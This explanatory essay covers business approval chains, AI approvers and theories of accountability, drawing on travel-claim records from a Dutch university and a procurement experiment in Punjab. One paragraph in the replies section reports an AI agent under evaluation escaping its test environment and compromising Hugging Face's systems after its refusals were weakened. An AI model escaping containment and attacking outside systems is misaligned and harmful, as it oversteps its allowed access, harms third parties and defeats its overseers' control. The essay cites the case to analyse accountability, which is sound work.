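# Business approvals, absent managers and AI agents: delay, delegation and accountability

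## How business approvals work and what an accountability gap would be

A business approval is the consent that a company requires from a particular person before it spends money, signs a contract or gives someone access to a system. Companies use approvals to keep spending within budget, to catch mistakes and fraud before money leaves, and to have somebody who can explain a decision afterwards. But requests have to wait when the approver is ill, travelling or busy. Some companies now let an AI agent (software built on an AI model that can act in other systems as well as produce text) give the consent instead. The payments company Ramp, for example, sells one that approves employees' expenses. If an agent's approval is wrong, someone will ask who is accountable for it. Well before such products existed, philosophers were disputing whether anyone can be accountable for a machine's decision.

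### One purchase, from request to payment

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a maintenance supervisor at a food factory needs an $8,400 replacement pump. She enters a request in the purchasing system, attaches a supplier's quotation and names the budget to charge. The system checks that the budget has enough money left and sends the request to her department head, who approves it. Because the pump will sit on a steam line, a safety engineer must approve it too. These two people are the approval chain, the sequence of people or systems that must each consent before a request takes effect. If either of them refuses or doesn't respond, the factory can't buy the pump.

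A buyer in the purchasing department then sends the supplier a purchase order, which commits the company. When the pump arrives, a warehouse clerk records the delivery. The supplier's invoice goes to the accounts department, where another clerk compares it with the order and the delivery record, and the treasurer releases the payment if all three agree. The company therefore has one set of checks before it commits itself and another before it pays, and a mistake that gets past the first set is much harder to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility among the features of a task that should decide how tightly to control whoever carries it out. It contrasts drafting an email, which can be undone, with sending one or executing a financial trade. A purchase order, like a trade, is hard to reverse.

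The request went to the department head rather than the finance director because of the company's delegation of authority, the written rule on who may approve what, up to which amount, and who may stand in for them. In the invented factory, a supervisor may approve up to $1,000, a department head up to $10,000 and the finance director up to $100,000. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, cites a smaller example from earlier research on organisational policies, in which a treasurer has both the power and the duty to pay invoices but needs a department head's consent above $500. Shariff, an independent researcher, is mainly interested in how authority on paper differs from authority in practice. A department head may hold the formal right to approve while everyone knows that his assistant decides. People work around such mismatches without much thought, but software that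 applies only the written rule will not. Shariff argues that AI agents remove the human judgement that used to compensate for bad documentation. His proposed method for measuring the mismatch has not yet been tested, though the mismatch itself will be familiar to most office workers.

Under a further rule, segregation of duties, the person who makes a request may not also approve it and make the payment. If the maintenance supervisor invented a supplier and a pump, she would have to deceive or recruit the department head, the warehouse clerk and someone in accounts to get the money out.

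Suppose the department head goes on holiday for two weeks. The delegation of authority names a deputy, but in a small department that may well be the maintenance supervisor, who cannot approve her own request. The system therefore escalates the request, meaning that it sends a doubtful or late item to someone else, usually more senior. In this case it goes to the finance director, who has never seen the steam line and has forty other requests in her queue. The company can let the pump wait or accept an approval from someone who knows less about pumps. A third option, fairly common but against the rules nearly everywhere, is for the department head to leave his password with a colleague. Absence is only one cause of delay, and records of travel claims at a Dutch university help to separate it from the others.

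### Fixed rules, recommendations and AI approvers

Companies have long used software to relieve managers of some approval work. Approvals described as "automated" differ a good deal in who makes the decision.

The oldest is a fixed rule. The factory might let its system approve any order below $500 from a listed supplier if the budget covers it. A person wrote the rule, others can read it, and anyone who knows the amount, the supplier and the budget can predict the result. When the rule allows a foolish purchase, either the rule or the data was wrong, and the company can find out which.

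Alternatively, an AI system can recommend and a person decide. The model reads the quotation, the spending policy and perhaps the maintenance history, then advises the department head to approve or refuse. The consent is still his, but he may not exercise any judgement, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. If he approves sixty items in five minutes, the company has sixty nominal approvals, meaning that his consent was recorded but he didn't really examine the requests.

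With an AI approver, the software's approval takes effect without a person confirming it. The department head may have written the policy that the model applies, and he may review a sample of its decisions each month, but the purchase order for the pump goes out before he sees it. If the company would still buy the pump when every human in the chain did nothing for a week, the AI is approving the purchase, not just recommending it. Many products use an AI approver for routine items and escalate the rest to a person, so this test has to be applied to each kind of item separately.

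An AI approver also complicates segregation of duties. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, applies the old rule to machines, so that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. If a company lets one AI agent draft the pump request and a second copy of the same model approve it, its records will have two entries. But the two copies may well miss the same errors, in which case the second entry adds little protection.

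### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

In everyday speech, calling someone "responsible" can mean that they must explain what happened, that they deserve blame, or that they must pay. People discussing AI often shift between these meanings.

The most useful definition of accountability comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever is entitled to an account, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens counts seven elements in this definition, and all of them must be present. If the department head writes a memo about the pump but nobody may question him about it, he has been transparent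 but not accountable. If an auditor can question him but his answers could never lead to consequences, he is still not accountable. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, but nobody has to impose them. They can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, or come from a body other than the forum.

Bovens was writing about public authority in the European Union, but the definition fits a company well enough. It also shows why an AI approver cannot take the department head's place in the accountability relationship. The software can produce a record and generate a justification, but it has no job, licence or reputation to lose. DeBardeleben calls this accountability asymmetry. After a bad decision, engineers may alter the model or switch it off, but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences. Tomašev and colleagues define good delegation, whether to humans or AI agents, as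 including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. On Bovens's definition, a company can transfer authority to an AI agent, but accountability has to stay with a person or an organisation.

Moral responsibility concerns whether praise or blame is fair. A department head who approved the wrong pump because the supplier forged a safety certificate must still explain the approval to the auditor, but blaming him would be unfair if the forgery was convincing.

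Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a loss, and it can exist even if no one was personally at fault. The factory may owe the supplier $8,400 for a useless pump even if every employee did nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the duty to answer. Companies can also overlook liability by assuming that someone else will cover the loss. Louise Burke, chief executive of the Open Data Institute, wrote in an accountancy magazine in July 2026 that responsibility for decisions made with AI rests with the organisation. She added that insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies, in some cases depending on whether they treat an output as professional advice or as a technology service.

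### The argument that nobody is responsible

An accountability gap exists when a decision causes harm and nobody can fairly or practically be made to answer for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) presents the best-known argument that learning machines create such gaps.

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she had control over what led to it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
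2. A learning machine acts on what it has picked up from experience as well as on its original program, so nobody, neither its maker nor its operator, can foresee or control its particular decision.
3. Therefore nobody is justly responsible for that decision.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses a meeting and her company loses money. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer can argue that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and that a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot bridge.

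Matthias considers the obvious remedy of having a human expert check each decision and take responsibility for it. Writing about software that diagnoses lung cancer, he answers that people built the machine for places without a pathologist, and that nobody would need it if an expert were available. The same could be said of an AI approver that a company installs because its managers are away. The parallel is imperfect because a remote district may have no pathologist for years, whereas a department head comes back from holiday. In the meantime, the company could appoint a deputy who is not also the person making requests.

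Matthias's claim about foresight fits today's AI approvers only partly. His clearest cases are machines that keep learning while they work, whereas the language model inside an approval product usually stays fixed between updates. The model is still opaque, since even its developers cannot tell from its internal numbers how it will treat a particular quotation. But the company can test it on old requests and estimate how often it goes wrong. Matthias argues in a footnote that such statistics do not settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their optimum is no guarantee against errors. A finance director might well disagree, since she accepts known rates of error every time she raises a spending limit, and nobody thinks this excuses her when the losses arrive. Much of the later debate is about whether knowing the error rate is enough to make someone responsible.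 Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his paper, but the law can make a company pay for what it could not foresee, so his conclusion about blame needs further argument before it can apply to liability.

### Four gaps and many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only part of the problem. They distinguish four gaps, which the table illustrates with invented versions of the pump purchase.

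| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame, since no one intended, foresaw or controlled the wrong | The AI approver accepts a forged quotation of a kind that it had always rejected in tests |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The department head cannot tell the supervisor why the system refused her request |
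| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its actions to a public forum | A city-owned factory buys through a vendor's system, and the vendor will not disclose how it works |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm beforehand | The manager who installs the system looks only at the hours it will save |

Only the culpability gap matches Matthias's argument. The others can arise even when someone is plainly to blame, and they need different remedies. An explanation of the model's output might help the department head talk to his supervisor, but it would not help a manager who never thought that preventing harm was part of the job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps long before learning machines did, because so many people contribute to what an organisation does.

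That older difficulty is usually called "many hands". As Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed it in 1996 among four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. The others were treating software bugs as unavoidable, using the computer as a scapegoat, and owning software without being liable for it. An AI approver involves more people and companies in the pump purchase, and each can blame the others. One company trained the model and another built the approval product. Someone in finance wrote the spending policy in ambiguous English, an administrator set the limit at $10,000, and the department head agreed to all of it in a meeting he barely remembers.

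Matthias's gap differs from the problem of many hands because it would remain even if one engineer built, owned and operated a learning machine by herself. A company can address the problem of many hands by naming one person who must answer for the AI approver. But naming her does not help her predict what the approver will do, and if Matthias is right, it does not make it fair to blame her.

### Replies to the argument

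Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts replies to the responsibility gap into those that doubt it exists, those that accept it without much concern, and those that consider it a serious worry.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap of its own. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that some harms are blameless and that, where blame is appropriate, it is indirect and falls on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, people should worry about machines whose level of risk is morally unacceptable. Their list omits the companies that buy and use the machines, but the same reasoning extends to them. At the factory, for example, a person decided to let software approve orders up to $10,000, and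 the risks of that decision were foreseeable.

A recent incident lends this reply some support. In July 2026 an AI agent under evaluation at OpenAI escaped its test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in roughly 17,600 actions. No human directed each step, but DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because OpenAI had instructed it to pursue advanced exploits, weakened its tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed. The people who made those choices did not need to foresee each of the agent's actions to be answerable for them.

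Anyone who traces responsibility back in this way has to show that the delegator could have known what kind of error to expect and had the power to limit or refuse the delegation. They also have to explain why a careless decision in January makes the delegator responsible for one particular bad order in June. Matthias allows that a lift maker might be at fault for selling the lift without proper warnings, but he regards that as a separate matter from the half hour on the 34th floor. The hardest case is a delegator who took every reasonable precaution, because defenders of tracing then have to say that the harm was nobody's fault and that this is acceptable.

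Some philosophers think responsibility gaps can be tolerable. Simpson and Müller, as discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, compare AI with bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took proper care, and society tolerates this as long as the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what proper care means for a bridge, while its meaning for AI is still in dispute. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne reports that Peter Königs also accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but denies that these need be a problem. Champagne thinks this position is incoherent, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that something is wrong. Champagne may be right about the words, but that doesn't tell a company how much loss it can accept when nobody answers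 for it. Anyone who thinks such gaps are tolerable needs to explain which losses are acceptable and who has agreed to bear them.

Another reply accepts that the gap exists and proposes that someone fill it by voluntarily taking responsibility. In *Taking Responsibility for AI*, a University of Oxford talk, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener asked whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by communicating the intention to do so, much as a person gives permission simply by consenting. For example, a finance director might sign a statement, before an AI approver goes live, that she will answer for whatever it approves. She could readily accept a duty to explain, and the firm could promise to pay. Blame is more doubtful, since most people would hesitate to say that a signature makes someone guilty of an error she could not have prevented. Defenders of this reply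 therefore have to say exactly what a person takes on. They also need to show that she has the standing and the means to deliver, that her acceptance gives the injured party something they were owed, and that she accepted freely, unlike a junior employee who signs because his manager told him to.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. His example is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but he owes the parents an answer and would wrong them if he shrugged and drove on. Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if she was not at fault. Dozens of people who build, test and run an AI system may meet this condition. He concedes that the argument is not conclusive, and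 other philosophers deny that the blameless driver is morally answerable at all. To apply the argument to an approval system, he would have to show that a person several steps from the pump order caused it. If he can, the company will have many answerable people, which in practice may closely resemble the problem of many hands.

### Four questions for reading a case

The philosophical dispute is unresolved, but a company can investigate a bad approval by asking more concrete questions, without settling the dispute first.

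1. Whom did the company assign to answer? The assignment has to exist before the error, with a name or an office attached and a forum that can demand an account. If the auditor learns who "owned" the AI approver only after the useless pump has arrived, the company has probably chosen someone convenient.

2. Could that person have known and intervened? This is Matthias's condition of control and foresight, brought down to working hours. It depends on what the department head could see, how many items he had to examine in a day, and whether he had the power to stop an order before it went out. Knowledge of the kind of error may be enough on the tracing view. Matthias would ask for more.

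3. Can anyone reconstruct the decision? An investigator would need the request, the quotation, the policy as it stood that day, the version of the model and the action that followed. A justification written by the model is useful evidence, but it may not describe what actually produced the approval, and an investigator should compare it with what the system does when given the same request again.

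4. Who bears the loss? It may be the company, its insurer, the software vendor, or somebody who had no part in the decision, such as a customer whose delivery is late because the production line stood still. Contracts settle some of this in advance, and courts have begun to settle more of it, in disputes involving Air Canada and the software company Workday. The answer can differ from the answer to the question about assignment: the finance director may have to explain the pump while the factory's owners pay for it.

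## Travel claims at a Dutch university: where approval time goes

The factory's pump order waited because the department head was on holiday, and most people who have chased a signature probably have a similar story. But few organisations publish records of their paperwork, so it is harder to establish how much of the delay in approvals comes from absence. In March 2020, Eindhoven University of Technology released two years of records from its travel expense system for the BPI Challenge, a competition in which analysts examine real data from one organisation. The records show how long approval took and how often approvers sent claims back, but not who was away, so the delay caused by absence has to be estimated by calculation.

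### The claims and their approvers

A lecturer who takes the train to a meeting in Utrecht can go and claim the fare afterwards. If she wants to fly to a conference in Lisbon, she needs a travel permit, which she should get before booking anything. According to *BPI Challenge* (2020), the International Conference on Process Mining's announcement of the competition, permits and claims pass through much the same approval chain. Each request goes to the travel administration, then the budget owner, then the lecturer's supervisor, and sometimes a director. An employee whose claim is sent back can correct and resubmit it, or drop it. Once everyone has approved a claim, the system requests payment.

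The budget owner and the supervisor presumably check different things. A budget owner is responsible for the money. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Mandate Order Ministry of Finance 2020* (2020), for instance, lets a director-general commit funds only within an allotted budget and makes the main budget holders responsible for proper financial management. A supervisor is better placed to know whether the lecturer had a good reason to go to Lisbon. When one person holds both roles, that person approves only once, according to *BPI Challenge 2020* (2020), the university's description of the dataset.

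The records cover 10,500 domestic claims, 6,449 international claims, 7,065 travel permits and some smaller categories. The median domestic claim is about €43 and the largest is about €3,300, although the university slightly altered individual amounts before releasing them.

Only two departments took part in the 2017 pilot, and the rest of the university joined in 2018. The process changed too. *A Robust and Accurate Approach to Detect Process Drifts from Event Streams* (2021), which tests a method for detecting such changes automatically, dates the change in domestic claims to 6 January 2018. After that, claims went to the administration first. Averages over the whole log therefore mix two processes, though most of the events come from the later one, since the change came roughly 10,000 events into a log of 56,437.

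### Nine days on average

The fullest analysis is *Business Process Intelligence Challenge 2020* (2020), by Klein, Lahann and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). It found that approval took an average of 9 days and 5 hours, from the employee's first submission to the payment request. Payment took another 3 days and 13 hours. These are calendar days, so approval took about six and a half working days. International claims averaged 11 days and domestic claims 8.

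Most claims were faster than average, because a minority of very slow ones pulled the average up. Three quarters took 9 days and 22 hours or less, which is barely longer than the mean, and the standard deviation was 16 days and 18 hours. Payment times varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2 days and 6 hours. Larger international claims also took longer. The median handling time, which apparently includes payment, was 9 days for claims below about €770 and 13 days or more for those above about €1,540. Closer scrutiny or extra approvers could explain the difference, but the log doesn't separate the two.

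Claimants account for some of this "approval time". If the administration returns a claim on Monday because a hotel receipt is missing, and the lecturer takes three weeks to find it, the DFKI measure counts all three weeks. Employees resubmitted 1,019 domestic claims (about 10%), some more than once. Of these, 978 were eventually paid and only 22 were rejected every time. Employees also resubmitted 1,405 international claims (22%), of which 1,345 were eventually paid. In both groups, about 96% of resubmitted claims were paid, so approvers were mostly sending claims back for correction and seldom refusing them for good.

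It was also unusual for a claim never to be approved. Klein and colleagues count 365 such domestic claims, or 3.5%. Some may have been drafts that the employee never submitted. The university paid two of the 365 anyway.

At the other extreme, the log contains 696 cases in which the administration approved a claim less than five seconds after the employee submitted it. Nobody can read a claim and its receipts in that time. The DFKI team suggests that the submitter and the administrator were the same person, or that the system approved the claim automatically. They also found supervisors' and directors' approvals with the same timestamp to the second. If software gave these approvals, the university was applying a fixed rule and recording the result under a human role. If people gave them, they were nominal approvals. An auditor who has only the log can't tell which, and so doesn't know whether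 to question an administrator or the person who configured the system. (Why people approve without looking is a question for the later case of Cigna's doctors.)

The DFKI report cites six permits whose final approval came after the trip, or a claim connected with it, had started or even finished. Employees estimated their travel dates when they applied, so the order is a little uncertain. But an approver who receives a request after the traveller has left can no longer prevent the trip and can only refuse to pay for it. The log doesn't show whether these travellers gave up waiting or had applied too late.

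### Which approver was slow?

The best evidence on individual roles comes from the permit records, which also include the claims that followed each trip. In these records, Klein and colleagues found that supervisors, employees and steps with no defined role in the log took the most time. Employees were slow partly because they had to take the trip before they could claim for it, and the supervisor was the only approver among the slowest. By comparison, the administration took a median of 3 minutes to approve a claim, so automating its check would do little to speed up a process like this one.

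In *Using process mining to compare different variants of the same reimbursement process*, Schrijver (2020) used the same records to compare domestic and international claims. He found that they differed in how often various events occurred and in the time between steps. He thinks these differences should be validated with the process owner before anyone acts on them.

*Abstractions, Scenarios, and Prompt Definitions for Process Mining with LLMs* (Berti, Schuster and van der Aalst, 2023) offers a hint about rejections by role. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4 a summary of the domestic claims and prompted it to find anomalies. Its output listed claims that the administration, the pre-approver (a role from the pilot year), the supervisor or the budget owner had rejected several times before approval, and suggested that employees were preparing claims badly or that nobody had explained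 the criteria to them. This fits the DFKI counts of resubmissions, but it is a model's commentary on a summary, and it doesn't include the number of rejections by each role. GPT-4 also flagged claims that a supervisor had approved without any earlier step as possible violations, though some of those may date from 2017, when the process was different.

None of this shows how much of the delay absence caused. ICPM states that nobody can identify staff members in the data, which give only the role of whoever performed each step. A claim that spent nine days with a supervisor may have waited because she was away, had many other claims to approve, or put the task off. The closest evidence comes from August, when employees filed fewer claims and approval took slightly longer, which the DFKI team reads as a possible holiday effect. A proper test would match each approver's claims against their leave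 records.

### Five causes of waiting

With better data, analysts can say more about why work waits. Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *Why am I Waiting?*, developed a method that requires the start and end time of every step and the identity of whoever performed it. The wait is the time between the moment a step could have started and the moment it did start. The method divides each wait among five causes:

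- **Batching:** the approver lets requests accumulate and deals with them together. The waiting counts as batching until the last request in the batch is ready.
- **Contention:** the approver is busy with requests that arrived earlier.
- **Prioritisation:** the approver is busy with requests that arrived later and jumped the queue.
- **Unavailability:** the approver is outside his or her usual working hours.
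- **Extraneous factors:** whatever the other four do not explain, such as work on another process or an event that the log does not contain.

When two causes overlap, the method assigns the time to whichever comes first in this list, so the shares add up to the whole wait.

Some delays in real offices have nothing to do with absence. In October 2024, Universiteit Leiden told staff to expect a delay of about 14 days because so many claims had come in, which is an example of contention (*Delay in processing declarations*, 2024). In a security-screening process examined in *Using Process Mining to Improve Digital Service Delivery* (2024), each applicant had to have a separate briefing, and scheduling it added 7 days on average. The process owner proposed reorganising the briefings.

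Lashkevich and colleagues applied their method to records from a manufacturer, covering 225 production cases and 46 workers or machines. Unavailability caused 57% of the waiting, batching 22%, prioritisation 9%, extraneous factors 8% and contention 4%. Work took up 6.8% of the total time. Eliminating unavailability would have raised that share to 14.6%.

The 57% for unavailability includes nights and weekends, so it does not prove that missing people are the main problem. The software infers each person's weekly timetable from the hours when they were active, and treats all other hours as unavailable. Someone who works 40 hours a week is off duty for 128 of the week's 168 hours, or 76%. A half-finished part that sits in a queue for a month will therefore accumulate a lot of "unavailability" even if every worker turns up for every shift.

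The method may also miss the kind of absence that holds up approvals, because a two-week holiday does not appear in a weekly timetable. Suppose a supervisor returns from leave and approves forty waiting claims in one morning. Because all forty were ready before she started and she handled them as a group, the method would probably classify them as a batch and attribute most of the delay to batching. Something similar happened when the researchers tested the method on 32 simulated logs. It found every cause they had planted, but it also reported 17 they had not. Some of these were batches that had formed while work piled up for people with limited hours. The unavailability figure therefore includes ordinary nights as well as absences, and some delay from real absences may be counted under batching instead.

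The Eindhoven log cannot settle the matter because it has only one timestamp per event and doesn't identify individuals. An organisation that records more than one timestamp per event and who did the work could use that data to plan ahead. In *How Will My Business Process Unfold?*, Ali, Dumas and Milani (2025) use timetables of this sort to predict the waiting and working time of each remaining step. Their example is a manager who expects a tenth of the staff to call in sick on Monday and wants to know how much work will be waiting for the rest. The method did especially well when people were available only rarely and intermittently.

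### What two holidays a year cost

A simple model illustrates how much delay absence can cause. A supervisor clears her whole queue once every working day, so a claim that arrives at a random moment waits half a day on average. But twice in a year of 250 working days, she goes away and 10 working days pass between clearings. Her year therefore consists of 230 one-day gaps and two ten-day gaps.

A claim is ten times as likely to arrive during a particular ten-day gap as during a particular one-day gap, and its average wait there is also ten times as long. Long gaps therefore count twice over, which is why the general formula contains a square. If V is the length of a gap and E[ ] means the average over all gaps, then

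mean wait = E[V²] / (2E[V])

For this supervisor, that is (230 × 1² + 2 × 10²) / (2 × 250), or 0.86 days. (If she misses ten clearings rather than nine, each long gap lasts eleven days and the answer is 0.94.)

Her holidays therefore add only 0.36 of a day, or about three working hours, to the average claim, but the delay is very uneven. The 92% of claims that arrive on ordinary days wait half a day. The other 8%, which are the ones people remember, wait five days on average and up to ten.

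The length of each absence matters as well as the total. If the supervisor took the same 20 days as four separate weeks, the mean wait would be 0.66 days. If she took them all at once, it would be 1.26 days. How often a supervisor opens her queue can matter more than her absences. If she never goes on holiday but opens it only every second day, claims wait one day on average, which is longer than under the colleague with two holidays. If she opens it weekly, the average is two and a half days.

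Claims at Eindhoven often need several approvers. If three people are each away 8% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one is away on a given day is 1 − 0.92³, or 22%. A claim that has to pass all three would wait about 2.6 working days in total, compared with 1.5 if nobody took leave. The actual average at Eindhoven was about 6.5, so holidays on this scale would explain only a small part of it. The resubmitted claims and infrequently opened queues are more likely explanations for much of the rest. This comparison is rough because nobody knows how often the real approvers opened their queues or how long they were away.

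The assumption of independence is also doubtful, as the August figures suggest. If all three approvers took the same two holidays, the chance that at least one was away would fall from 22% to 8%. A claim would face one long delay instead of possibly three, but nobody would be left to stand in for the absent approvers.

### Remedies without AI

Companies had several remedies for absent approvers long before they could buy an AI approver. The table applies them to the supervisor with two holidays, assuming that anyone who takes over her queue clears it daily and that deadlines are five working days.

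| Arrangement | Mean wait (working days) | Longest wait (working days) |
|---|---|---|
| No cover | 0.86 | 10 |
| A stand-in approves while she is away | 0.50 | 1 |
| Late claims escalate to someone else | 0.78 | 6 |
| Late claims count as approved | 0.76 | 5 |
| The company abolishes her approval | 0 | 0 |

A stand-in removes nearly all the delay that absence causes and weakens accountability the least, provided that the supervisor names him before she leaves and he uses his own login. He is then responsible for what he approves, and she is responsible for having chosen him. The log should record that he acted in her place, because a later auditor may want to know why a junior colleague approved a director's flight. In practice, stand-ins fail when they are afraid to use their authority and leave awkward requests until the supervisor returns, which brings back the delay. Small departments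 also have the same problem as the factory, where the obvious stand-in was the person making the request.

Escalation after a deadline mainly limits the worst delays. It does less to reduce the average delay, because for half of the claims that arrive during an absence, the absence ends before the deadline. At Eindhoven, the system rerouted a claim to the supervisor if the budget holder did not approve it within seven days. The process owner asked entrants in the challenge how often this happened, but Klein and colleagues replied that they could not determine this from the data. The process description did not specify when the seven days began, and the log did not mark rerouted claims. Budget holders could still approve claims after the deadline, and supervisors could approve them before it.

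That missing information matters for accountability because a supervisor who approves a rerouted claim may not control the budget. If the budget later runs out, she can say that she judged only the purpose of the trip, and the budget owner can say that he never approved the claim. The rule may also tempt a budget owner who dislikes refusing people to let the week run out. A company can address both problems fairly cheaply by recording each escalation as a separate event, with the reason, and by having someone ask about approvers whose claims often escalate.

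Approval by default goes further, because a claim takes effect if nobody objects in time. As with an AI approver, the purchase goes ahead even if every human in the chain does nothing, but no AI is needed. An auditor could ask the supervisor why she didn't object, but "I was in hospital" would be a complete answer. If anyone is to be accountable for a default approval, it has to be the person who set the deadline and chose which claims it covers, much as the author of a fixed spending rule answers for its results. Default approval may be acceptable for a €43 train fare, which the university could recover from the next claim if it was wrong. It is a poor way to authorise a flight to Lisbon, because the lecturer may have bought a non-refundable ticket by the time anyone looks at the permit.

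Fewer levels of approval save time even when nobody is away. Cutting the chain from three approvers to two removes an average wait of 0.86 days and lowers the chance of an absence from 22% to 15%. It can also make accountability clearer, because a sole approver cannot shift the blame, while each of three may assume that the other two have looked properly, a small-scale version of the problem of many hands. What is lost depends on what the removed approver checked. If only the budget owner knew that the money had run out, his signature was useful and needs a replacement, perhaps an automatic budget check. If he approved whatever the administration had passed, little is lost. An experiment in public purchasing in Punjab helps to show whether extra approvers improve decisions at all.

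None of these arrangements would have helped the lecturer who forgot her hotel receipt. A form that requires a receipt for hotel claims could prevent some claims at Eindhoven from being sent back, without changing who approves them or who is accountable for them.

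## Public purchasing in Punjab: taking decisions away from a slow approver

The travel records from Eindhoven show how long approvers took, but not whether their checks were worth the wait. The best way to find out is to take some authority away from an approver and see what happens. Economists did this in Punjab, Pakistan, where government accountants must approve public offices' spending. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports that purchasing officers given more freedom from these accountants paid an average of 9% less for goods of the same quality.

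### Four groups of purchasing officers

The experiment covered 600 procurement officers who buy supplies for public offices in 26 districts. The researchers tracked their purchases of generic goods such as pens. In many offices, these goods made up more than half of non-salary spending. An accountant monitors each officer and checks the paperwork before the government pays, a check that auditors call a pre-audit.

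The researchers divided the officers into four groups. One carried on as before, one got more autonomy, one could earn bonuses for good value, and one got both the autonomy and the chance to earn bonuses. They included the last group because a bonus may achieve little if the officer isn't free to act on it.

Autonomy had two parts, according to VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a summary of the study for general readers. The accountant could ask only for documents on a fixed list, so he could no longer delay a payment by requesting others. The officer could also spend part of the office's budget at his or her own discretion, while the accountant kept his role for the rest.

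To compare prices fairly, the researchers had to know what each office had bought, since a good pen costs more than a bad one. They trained the officers to enter detailed descriptions of their purchases on a website, and auditors checked the goods against the entries. The researchers then used the descriptions to work out what each item should have cost. Offices had paid between 3.5 and 115 rupees for pens worth 25 rupees.

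### Lower prices, but no faster spending

VoxDev puts the saving from autonomy at 8–9% of the average unit price. The change cost almost nothing, and even in this fairly small group of offices it saved enough to run five more schools for a year or add 75 hospital beds.

Bonuses had much less effect on prices, close to zero on average. The government bought so much that it still saved an estimated $1.45 for every $1 it paid in bonuses. If the true saving were about a third smaller, the bonuses would have cost more than they saved.

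Neither treatment had a discernible effect on when offices spent their money, so the experiment is better evidence about what an approver can cost than about how to shorten a wait. It also doesn't show why prices fell. Suppliers may charge more when they expect to be paid late, but if that were the main reason, one might expect the timing of spending to change as well. Another possible reason is paperwork. An officer who needs a document that only established government suppliers can provide has to buy from them, even if a nearby shop is cheaper.

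Some kinds of abuse also don't show up in prices. An officer could buy from a cousin at the market rate, or take the pens home after the auditor had counted them. He could also buy twice as many pens as the office needed, although the researchers found no discernible change in the amount or variety of goods, which is evidence against this happening on a large scale. Autonomy also weakened segregation of duties, because officers could choose and buy goods with part of the budget without anyone else's consent. But they still had to record what they bought, and knew that someone might check. The result therefore supports fewer checks before a purchase only where good records and later checks exist. VoxDev draws a similar conclusion and recommends rigorous audits after purchase.

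### Slow accountants and prompt ones

The average hides a large difference between accountants. Bandiera and colleagues judged an accountant's slowness by how much he tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. This measure is sensible because an annual budget normally expires then, so even a procrastinator has to deal with whatever is left. But it does not directly measure days spent waiting, and an accountant whose officers submitted their requests late might look slower than he was.

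Autonomy saved about 15% where the accountant was slow in this sense. Bonuses worked best under prompt accountants, where they saved about 6%. An officer can earn a bonus by finding a cheaper supplier, but only if the accountant approves the purchase. Under a slow accountant, the bonus rewards an outcome that the officer has little control over.

These two figures are less certain than the average. Officers under the same accountant are all subject to his habits, so 600 officers provide far fewer than 600 separate comparisons between slow and prompt accountants. The researchers decided which officers got autonomy but not which accountants were slow, and districts with slow accountants may differ in other ways, such as having fewer suppliers.

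Taking decisions away from slow accountants saved more than it did elsewhere, so they do not seem to have been using the extra time to get the government better prices. If they had been slow because they were careful and caught more waste, taking work away from them should have raised prices, or at least saved less than it did elsewhere. VoxDev calls the slow accountants "extractive", which sounds like an accusation of bribe-taking, but according to a footnote, the researchers take no position on whether the delays came from corruption or laziness.

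Moving authority to the officers helped because, on average, the accountants wasted more than the officers did. The same reform could easily lose money in another organisation where the approver is prompt and knows the market but the buyer is careless. The experiment was also too short to show who would apply for these jobs if the autonomy became permanent. Dishonest people might become more interested in the purchasing officer's job, but less interested in the accountant's.

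### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers an economic theory that helps explain how an approver can add cost without adding protection. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shariff describes the same mismatch between authority on paper and authority in practice, and Aghion and Tirole explain how it can arise.

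In their account, real authority depends on who has the information. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but if she knows little about the proposal, she risks replacing it with something worse. It is therefore sensible for her to approve it, even though her approval is nominal.

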